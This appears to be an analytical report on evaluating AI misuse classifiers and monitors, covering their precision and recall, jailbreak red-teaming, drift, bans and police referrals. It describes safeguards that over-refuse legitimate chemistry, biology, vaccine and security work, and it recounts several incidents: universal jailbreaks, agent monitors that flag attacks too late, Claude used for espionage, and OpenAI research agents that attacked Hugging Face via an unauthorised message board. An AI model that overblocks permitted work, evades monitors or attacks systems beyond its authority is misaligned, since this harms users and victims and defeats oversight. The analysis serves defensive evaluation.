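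Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newer system and made about 198,000 attempts to attack it. They found one *high-risk vulnerability*, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find within the programme. It is weaker evidence that the newer system is better than its predecessors, because one discovery is a very small number. The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The cascade without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts, and at its rate the same result would happen nearly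 half the time. (Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, though real attackers learn from each one.)

The programme also couldn't rule out attacks by people with more skill or better tools. No participant fully broke the cascade without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

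One discovery in 198,000 attempts isn't a miss rate either, because red-teaming estimates how hard it is to beat the classifier on purpose, not what share of the misuse in live traffic it catches. The test was also narrow. An attack that extracted good answers to four questions would not count as high-risk, and all the questions concerned weapons capable of mass harm.

### Why misses are harder to count

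The provider can measure precision by labeling a sample of flagged exchanges. To measure recall, it has to find the harmful exchanges it didn't flag. In the example, ten of the nearly 10 million unflagged exchanges are harmful.

Suppose staff label a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no misuse. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.03% of unflagged exchanges could still be misuse. This limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 5%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. At the provider's volume, that is up to about 3,000 missed exchanges a day. With 90 correct flags a day, recall could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. To show that the classifier misses fewer than 100 exchanges a day, staff would have to label about 300,000 unflagged exchanges and find no misuse.

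*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a software security scanner that looks for flaws in MCP servers, the programs that connect AI models to outside tools. The researchers checked 120 files that their scanner had passed and found real flaws in two. That is 1.7% of the files checked, but the 95% interval ran from 0.5% to 5.9%, and they concluded that they couldn't calculate recall for the whole population.

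Sampling by score makes much better use of the labellers' time. Suppose eight of the ten missed exchanges are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. Staff who label those 10,000 will find all eight, while a random sample of the same size would contain 0.01 of the ten on average. Staff can also label one in ten exchanges from a wider band of scores and multiply the number of missed exchanges they find by ten to estimate the band's total.

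But the other two exchanges may have low scores because the attacker disguised them well, and a security team most wants to find those misses. The provider should therefore keep part of the sample random. It can also send known harmful exchanges through the running system to measure recall directly for the kinds of misuse it already knows about. Reports from victims, researchers and other companies can reveal others, but nobody can calculate a reliable rate from them.

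A flag may also come too late. Pramod and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a long task and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags the task at message 71 has detected the misuse under the usual definition of recall, but the attacker already has the passwords. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack.

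One study tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. When the attacker had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at distinguishing harmful transcripts from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.95. But all the monitors were poor at flagging these attacks at the right time. A provider that blocks exchanges as they happen should count late flags as misses, while one that only reviews stored traffic may reasonably count them as catches.

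### When labellers are wrong or disagree

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. When misuse is very rare, even careful labellers' mistakes can outnumber the classifier's misses. If a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will appear to contain about ten misses. Scaled up to a full day's traffic, that gives an estimate of 10,000 misses, when the real number is ten. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

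The provider needs to decide in advance how to count unclear cases. In the scanner study, the researchers counted undecidable cases as false positives, which kept their estimate of precision low. But counting unclear cases as harmless among unflagged exchanges would hide possible misses and make recall look better. Publishing a range is safer. If labellers find 60 clearly harmful exchanges and 100 unclear ones among 5,090 flags, precision is between 1.2% and 3.1%.

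Classifiers can also have different measured error rates because they were trained to apply different policies. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, notes that two of the classifiers in its comparison have extra categories such as privacy and elections. A flag in one of those categories counts as an error under the Polish policy, even if it is correct under the classifier's own policy.

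### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, the provider should flag it when p times the cost of a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong flag. This is the same as flagging when:

p > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, the provider should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Very low precision can therefore be reasonable when monitoring for biological weapons, though not for mild rudeness. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that more false alarms may be justified when a flag prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

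A classifier's score is usually not the probability that an exchange is harmful. Suppose half of the classifier's training examples were harmful, and in a similarly balanced set, 90% of the examples that score 0.9 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic, where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the odds at that score fall to about 9 to 100,000, or a 1 in 11,000 chance that the exchange is harmful. This calculation assumes that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in training as in live traffic, which favors the classifier.

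The provider should also compare the extra catches and extra wrong flags that result from each change in threshold. If lowering the threshold raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38% and recall from 85% to 90%, the provider catches five more harmful exchanges a day but wrongly flags 33,000 more harmless ones, or 6,600 for each extra catch. The average across all catches at the lower threshold is only about 420 wrong flags per catch, so judging the change by that average would make it look much better than it is.

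All of this depends on the base rate of harmful cases, which companies rarely know. *Evaluating Deception* recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates, and separately for groups of requests with different base rates. It also suggests checking only the most important decisions, which raises the share of harmful cases among the items checked. The furniture retailer could, for example, run its strictest classifier only when the assistant is about to reveal an address.

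### Uneven errors across professions and languages

A classifier with a low average false-positive rate can still work badly for some groups of users. The classifiers that added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on ordinary traffic added many more on chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On harmless exam questions, the false-positive rate was 1.50% for general chemistry from the MMLU test and 26.05% for much harder chemistry from the GPQA test. They found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were less able to distinguish difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

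These errors barely change the overall false positive rate. If 1% of a provider's traffic were chemistry and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of it, chemistry would add 0.034 percentage points to the overall rate. A chemist who asked 20 questions a day would have one wrongly flagged about every day and a half, yet the provider could still report an overall rate near 0.05%.

Small language groups have a similar problem. If 1% of a sample of 5,000 conversations is in Polish, that is 50 conversations. Even if the classifier flags none of them, its flag rate for Polish could be as high as 5.8%. To measure a small group properly, a provider has to take a separate, larger sample from it.

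Classifiers can also differ widely on the same Polish traffic. *Baszta* cites an earlier study of real Polish users, in which precision was 77.7% for one classifier built for Polish, 31.6% for another and 11.4% for a small multilingual model. These figures show that a company serving Polish customers can't choose a classifier from English results. They don't prove that the classifiers work worse in Polish than in English, since nobody measured both on comparable traffic.

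### Test sets and live traffic

An *over-refusal test set* is a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. OR-Bench, the one Anthropic used in 2025, helps developers check whether a classifier reacts to alarming words. Because its makers chose difficult requests, a classifier's error rate on it is usually much higher than on live traffic. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to allow up to five percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench but only half a point more on WildChat's longer conversations.

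Even WildChat, a set of real conversations, doesn't exactly predict refusal rates on live traffic. Anthropic adjusted the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic the older design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. WildChat comes from ChatGPT users who agreed to share their conversations, and they may ask different things from Claude users.

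Precision can depend as much on the mix of harmless items as on the base rate. For the detector of hijacked agents, precision at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them looked suspicious, and 3.9% when all of them did. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* concludes that a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless items.

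A high share of harmful items in a test set can make a classifier look better than it is. One of *Baszta*'s test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful, so a classifier that flags almost everything can get a good F1 score. According to *Baszta*, that classifier's precision can fall below 10% on real traffic. A company therefore needs the difficult set to find weaknesses and a sample of its own traffic to estimate how many customers will be wrongly flagged.

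### Drift

Error rates go out of date as users, attackers and models change, a problem called *drift*. In December, the retailer's customers send more gifts to other people's addresses, so a classifier that worked well in October may start flagging ordinary gift orders.

Software can detect such changes without labels by comparing recent traffic with earlier traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports tests of this approach with four safety classifiers. The software raised an alarm after 91.5% of the changes the researchers introduced, and in 5.6% of matching streams in which nothing had changed. In 86.8% of cases, it detected the change and raised no alarm in the matching stream.

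An alarm of this kind means that the traffic looks different, not that the classifier is making more mistakes. A new group of customers could change the traffic without changing the error rates, and an attacker who disguises misuse in a new way could send too few messages to set off an alarm. The provider therefore still needs fresh labels. It can also rerun a fixed set of labelled exchanges each week. If the results change, somebody has probably altered the classifier or its settings, and the provider can check the infrastructure-change log. If the results stay the same while the flag rate rises, the traffic has probably changed.

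### Biologists and security staff

The most visible complaints about false positives in 2026 concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* calls the result "a flood of false positives". Anthropic has said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users.

Scientists have had trouble with other safeguards as well. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher answering the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines describes using ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to plan the design of one. The researcher reports that safeguards against biological harm restricted this work, and asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. This is one person's account, so it can't show how often such restrictions happen. But it describes a harm that a flag rate leaves out, since blocking a vaccine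 project matters more than blocking a trivia question.

Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in August, which mainly helped students, patients and clinicians. Anthropic said that Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure also doesn't measure how much the error rate fell for any particular person, and a virologist may have noticed no change.

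A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that legitimate prompts triggered Fable 5's safeguards far more often than the 5% average Anthropic reported. Words such as "CVE", the label for an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws, were often enough to trigger them. Anthropic's average could still be correct, because security teams use these words much more than most other users do. The practitioner's claim is based on one team's tests, without a published count.

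Some of these blocks are not classifier errors. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* lists work that Anthropic blocks by default even though it has legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a system. A security tester blocked from doing this would count the block as a false positive, but Anthropic would count it as a true positive because the classifier followed its policy.

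Changing the policy can therefore reduce false positives without improving the classifier. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest security safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Like the biology update, the announcement gives no figure for missed misuse.

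Anthropic has also responded by verifying who is asking. Its *Real time cyber safeguards*, updated on 6 October 2026, describes three levels of access to its newer models for approved security professionals. If misuse is rarer among verified professionals, a suspicious question from one of them is less likely to be harmful, so the company can set a higher threshold for them. Verification helps less when the suspects are themselves professionals. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers whom it suspected of using Claude for bioweapon work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a legitimate scientist could ask many of the same questions.

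## From a flag to a decision

After a classifier flags an exchange, a person or a program has to choose a response, which can range from a note in a log to a call to the police.

| Response | What a mistake costs the user | Evidence that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Staff may later read a harmless conversation | One score over a low threshold |
| Route to another model | A weaker answer | One score over a moderate threshold |
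| Block the answer | No answer, and time lost rephrasing | One high score |
| Warn the user | Worry, and perhaps reluctance to ask again | One high score for a clear violation |
| Restrict the account | Hours or days without some or all features | Repeated violations, or a serious one |
| Ban the account | Loss of the service and perhaps of saved work | A pattern that a person has checked, or one unmistakable and serious violation |
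| Report to the authorities | A police visit, an investigation or an arrest | Signs of danger to someone, or material that the law requires the provider to report |

The last column is a judgement, since companies rarely publish their thresholds. Harsher responses need stronger evidence, partly because mistakes harm the user more. They may also add less protection. If the provider has already blocked an answer about making a poison, a ban only prevents whatever the person would have asked next, and one exchange is poor evidence of what that would be. A ban therefore needs evidence about how someone uses the service over time, while a police report usually needs evidence about what they may do outside it.

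A serious enough violation can justify a ban even if the user has few past violations. Uploading one file that matches a known image of child abuse may be enough, while fifty rude messages may not be. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity, past violations and legal requirements among the factors the company considers.

OpenAI announced graded responses in autumn 2026. When a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI bans accounts that it decides have broken its rules on violent activity.

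When a user asks for child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT shows a warning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspends the account for 24 hours. But Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which cites OpenAI's help page, reports that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and has no standard suspension length. Users can appeal, but an appeal doesn't restore access by itself, so a user suspended by mistake could wait out the whole suspension before the mistake is corrected.

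### Adding flags together

The simplest way to get stronger evidence is to count an account's flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and someone sends 1,000 harmless exchanges in a month. The chance of at least one wrong flag is 39%, but the chance of three or more is only 1.4%. If someone else sends 20 harmful requests, disguised so well that the classifier catches only 30% of them, the chance of at least three flags is 96%.

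This calculation assumes that flags are independent of each other, which is often wrong. At the error rate measured on chemistry conversations, a chemist who asks 20 questions a day would be wrongly flagged about 20 times a month, over three times the average for the person sending harmful requests. Counting flags alone would make the chemist look like the worse offender, so someone has to check what the flags are about.

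Counting flags by account also misses an attacker who opens 30 accounts and sends one part of a harmful task from each. If the attacker used one payment card for all of them, grouping flags by card would reveal the connection. But a card doesn't always identify the user, since a parent may pay for a whole family, an employer may pay for its staff, and a thief may use a stranger's card.

Network addresses link even more innocent people. If 5,000 students at a university each have ten harmless exchanges a day through one address, the classifier will wrongly flag about 25 of those exchanges. The provider therefore needs to compare flags with total traffic, because 25 flags would be normal for 50,000 exchanges but not for 100. Mobile networks and VPNs also route many strangers' traffic through shared addresses, and an attacker can easily switch addresses.

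A pattern in the requests, such as the same odd wording from dozens of accounts, can expose an attacker who changes both cards and addresses, but it can also pick out people who copied a popular prompt from the internet. Two links together are stronger evidence than either alone, unless they have the same innocent cause. For example, students in one class may share an address and send nearly identical questions about the same assignment.

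When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Investigators can also ban a whole group at once, as they did with the Russian accounts described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). If they link accounts incorrectly, they could ban people who had done nothing wrong. It is safer to use a link as a reason to examine an account and to require some evidence from the account itself before banning it.

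Business accounts have the opposite problem, because thousands of people may use one account. If the furniture retailer called Anthropic directly, flags from all its shoppers would count against the retailer, and a ban would shut down the assistant for everyone. With a user label such as u-58c1 on each call, the retailer could find the shopper responsible and restrict only that person.

### Too many flags to read

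The imaginary provider that handles 10 million exchanges daily gets about 5,100 flags a day at the lower of its two false-positive rates. Reviewing each flag for three minutes would take about 255 hours a day. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the provider needs about 42 reviewers on duty each day, or roughly 60 on staff to cover weekends. About 90 of the flags are correct, so staff would spend nearly three hours reading for each harmful exchange they found.

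Most flags therefore need automated triage. If a second classifier keeps 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, about 1,090 remain, and reading them takes 54 hours. Software can then merge flags from the same account into one case and put possible threats to life at the top of the queue. It can also take mild actions, such as blocking an answer, without waiting for a person.

Staff should still read a random sample of the flags that the software closes. In this example, the software would close about 4,000 flags a day, including four or five correct ones closed by mistake. A daily sample of 100 would take five hours to read and would find one of these mistakes about every nine days. This is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but the sample could reveal a sudden failure.

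A more precise classifier reduces the number of flags that need triage. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images in early tests with partners and still found as many abusive ones. This would also spare reviewers some of the distress of looking at the images.

### What reviewers see and how others check them

At OpenAI, trained reviewers assess a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They need this context because a question about a fatal dose is more worrying after a complaint about a husband than after a page of nursing notes. Reviewers can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it for further review. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate it for longer and assess the risk using structured criteria.

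Reviewers make mistakes too. Even after triage, over 90% of the flags in the example are wrong, so reviewers might stop reading carefully because dismissing a case is usually right. The provider can test for this by adding exchanges with known labels to the queue. For a ban, a second reviewer should decide without seeing the first decision or the classifier's score, since either could influence them. A more experienced person can settle disagreements.

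The provider can then use the corrected labels to retrain the classifier or adjust its threshold. The nurse's question becomes a hard negative, a harmless example that resembles misuse. Staff have to label each exchange separately from the action taken against the account, because an account that deserves a ban may also contain hundreds of harmless exchanges. If a reviewer dismissed a case because of something the classifier never receives, such as proof of the user's profession, the label could make the classifier less accurate, since the training data might then contain identical texts with opposite labels.

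Labels from this process also come mainly from traffic the classifier has already flagged. They can teach it to make fewer false alarms, but they include almost no examples of the misuse it misses. If the provider retrains on these labels alone, the classifier may become steadily more lenient while its measured precision improves. The provider therefore needs to add examples of missed misuse found in other ways.

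### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026. The table compares them with figures for two earlier periods from Anthropic (2025) and a later edition.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
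| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, but misuse may not have risen as much. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. The 2026 page also mentions the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. Some of the 11.4 million people may have been banned only because they used Claude from a country where it isn't allowed, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

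In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, equal to about 0.4% of the number it imposed. The share of bans that were wrong may be higher, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans. Someone with a free account may find it easier to open another than to appeal. Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that were appealed. If the same share of the other bans were wrong, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. That estimate is probably too high, since people who feel wronged have more reason to appeal, but the published figures don't rule it out.

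Reversals are also uncertain evidence of which bans were wrong. Anthropic judges appeals against its own decisions, so it may repeat the original mistake. It may also restore an account as a second chance even though the ban was correct. Companies can also restore accounts without an appeal. According to a reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, OpenAI reported resolving the accounts affected by a mass suspension on 5 July 2026. Accounts restored this way might not appear in a count of successful appeals.

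A random sample of bans would give a much better estimate of the share that are wrongful. If new reviewers examined 1,000 bans and found 20 wrong ones, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Two percent of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans is roughly 230,000.

OpenAI publishes less that is useful here. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also files a separate report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and counts several actions on one piece of content separately. Comparing those totals with Anthropic's bans would be misleading.

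### Reports the law requires

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. NCMEC makes the reports available to police.

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period. The difference may reflect how many people use each service, which image features it offers and how each company searches, so it doesn't show where abuse is more common.

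A provider has less discretion over these reports than over reports of possible violence. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, and the law specifies where to send it. With a violent conversation, the provider has to predict whether the user will hurt someone.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead at the school from an apparent self-inflicted wound. Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025 and had considered telling the police.

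O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but didn't refer it, because they didn't find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that some had urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

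After the ban, the attacker returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who returned after a ban, but the company found this account only after her name became public. If it had linked the accounts earlier, her further use might have changed the reviewers' assessment of the risk and given OpenAI a reason to reconsider its decision.

O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since brought in mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts and made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the banned account if it were discovered today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its detection thresholds.

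OpenAI's official threshold has barely changed. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI described the old threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and in April it still required an imminent and credible risk of harm. The change is in how much of a plan the user has to reveal before reviewers can conclude that such a risk exists.

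O'Leary wrote on 26 February that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which seems to place it before the shooting. OpenAI could perhaps have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, but O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. A company that loosens its referral rule needs to apply the new rule to recent cases as well as future ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). British Columbia and the local school board sued him and the company in September. No court has tested the claims or applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of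 Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A journalist has revealed some of the conversations (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Without the full record, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers misapplied the old threshold or whether the threshold itself was too high.

### Whether to tell the police sooner

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a provider has only part of the evidence. Police may know that the same person owns guns or has threatened a classmate, which could make an otherwise ambiguous conversation alarming. A ban does nothing about a danger outside the service, and it may end the provider's only view of it. Waiting for a user to state a target and a date also means missing attackers who keep those details to themselves.

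Referrals can work when the threat is clear. bzh.life's *Potential killer exposed himself in conversations with ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper Bild, describes a man who wrote about kidnapping, raping and killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms. Because he had identified his intended victim, the case gives little evidence of how well a looser rule would work.

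The argument against a lower threshold is that most people who write about violence won't commit any. If one in 500 people referred under a lower threshold were planning an attack, police would investigate 499 others for each attacker. According to CityNews, OpenAI says that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Such a visit could be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. People with violent thoughts may also stop discussing them if they expect the provider to call the police, which would remove a chance to direct them towards help.

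A company can take steps between a ban and a police report. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI already notifies parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. This would be little use if the parent were the intended victim, and it leaves out most adults, but it may be suitable when a teenager's behavior is worrying but not imminently dangerous.

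OpenAI's newer criteria seem better than the old ones, because a detailed written plan is a poor test of whether somebody is dangerous. It is much harder to say whether the company now refers too many people to law enforcement. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

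A referral can lead to weeks of detention before a trial. In one case that OpenAI cited, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had prompted or encouraged what he wrote. A provider that refers a conversation should therefore send both sides of the relevant part.

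OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country.

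## Reconstructing an incident from the records

To reconstruct an incident, investigators match entries from several records by request ID, credentials or time until they know who did what and in what order.

### A stolen key

Suppose the furniture retailer normally spends about $100 a day on model calls. On Monday 12 October, someone in its finance team notices that it spent about $190 a day from Friday to Sunday. The bill also lists calls in AWS's Oregon Region, where the retailer runs nothing. The thief has changed no settings, so no configuration alert has gone off, and without the spending figures the theft might continue for months. But the bill gives only totals, which could also come from an engineer's unannounced experiment.

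CloudTrail's entries for Oregon show that every call used an access key belonging to a script for compiling sales reports, and came from network addresses that the retailer doesn't recognise. The first call was at 01:12 UTC on 2 October. The thief made about 40 calls a day for the first week, which added less than a dollar to the daily bill, and then about 5,000 a day from 9 October. Without this metadata, the retailer would know that someone was spending its money but not which key to disable, so it would have to replace every key that can call a model, including the assistant's. It would also date the start of the theft a week too late.

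A script that adds up sales shouldn't need a language model, so staff check how it got permission to call one. The infrastructure-change log shows that an engineer granted the permission on 21 September, for every model in every Region, to try out automatic summaries. The engineer then forgot to remove it. Without this entry, the retailer couldn't rule out that the thief had granted the permission and so also controlled an administrator's login. The same log shows that nobody used the stolen key to create new users or keys. Without that check, the retailer might disable the key but leave the thief another way in. Neither log shows how the thief got the key, which someone may have copied from an old code file months earlier.

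The retailer had turned on invocation logging in Oregon as a precaution, so it can look up the text of the thief's calls by request ID. Since 9 October, the thief has used nearly all of them to generate short delivery notices in a parcel company's name, each addressed to a named person and requesting a small fee. Any one notice would look ordinary, but they look like fraud because a sales-report script requested 15,000 of them. The retailer can now warn the parcel company, give the police a list of intended victims and check whether any of its own customers are on it. Metadata alone would have shown how long the thief's prompts were but not what they were for. Even the full text can't show whether the thief sent the notices or whether anyone paid.

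The retailer then reports the theft to AWS. Suppose AWS has kept its classifiers' scores, and the thief's exchanges scored fairly high for fraud but below the threshold for a flag. AWS searches for other accounts with a sudden run of similar scores and finds six. Three of them received calls from the thief's network addresses, so their owners have probably had keys stolen too. The other three may be delivery companies writing real notices, so AWS needs more evidence before it restricts them. Without the scores, AWS would have to search the text of all its customers' calls, most of which it may not have kept, and each owner would treat the theft as isolated.

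Real thefts can last longer than this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the calls with those of the keys' owners. Mixed calls like these would be harder to spot than those in the retailer's case, where the script had never called a model before. They also make it easier to blame the owner, because the harmful calls appear under the owner's name. A provider that banned the account with the most flags could ban the victim.

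### What outsiders could check in Anthropic's reports

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Anthropic published its account on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

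Some security researchers criticised the account because it gave defenders little to verify. It listed no *indicators of compromise*, such as the network addresses, domain names and file hashes that an attacker leaves behind. A company that feared it was one of the 30 targets therefore had nothing to search for in its logs. Outsiders also couldn't check the figure of 80 to 90%, since it depends on conversation logs that only Anthropic had and on how Anthropic divided the work into parts.

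The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the campaign didn't happen. A provider's best evidence is the conversations themselves, which it has good reason not to publish because they may contain victims' data and working attack methods. Indicators, such as network addresses and the names of malicious programs, are much easier to share, and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes them for several operations.

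Anthropic describes the operators of GTG-10007, the operation against roughly 50 organisations, as Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, and says that two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. It doesn't publish the evidence for this. It also doesn't say when the operation began or when Anthropic's staff noticed it, only that it disrupted all the cases in its report between December 2025 and August 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the operators had used Claude for days or months.

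Anthropic also describes far fewer break-ins than targets. It says the operators took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retail company's production systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It doesn't say how many of the other attempts succeeded.

A provider may not know whether an attack succeeded either, since its prompt logs include only the results that the attacker's software sends back to the model. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic writes that criminals who had broken into an energy company "claimed" they could control the chargers in customers' homes. The wording is careful because an attacker may exaggerate and a model may report a success it didn't have. Confirming the claim would require the energy company's own records.

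### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published much more information after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The attack came from an internal test, not from a customer's deployment, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The case therefore can't show how often deployed systems carry out such attacks, but it is the most detailed public example of an investigation based on AI logs.

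Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have explained the attack alone. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they read. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and to about 1,300 transcripts.

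The first 285 or so transcripts OpenAI provided came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so they over-represented agents that took part in the attack. An estimate of how many agents had joined would be too high if it were based on this set. After METR pointed out limits like this, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board for any purpose. Some of these were already in the first set.

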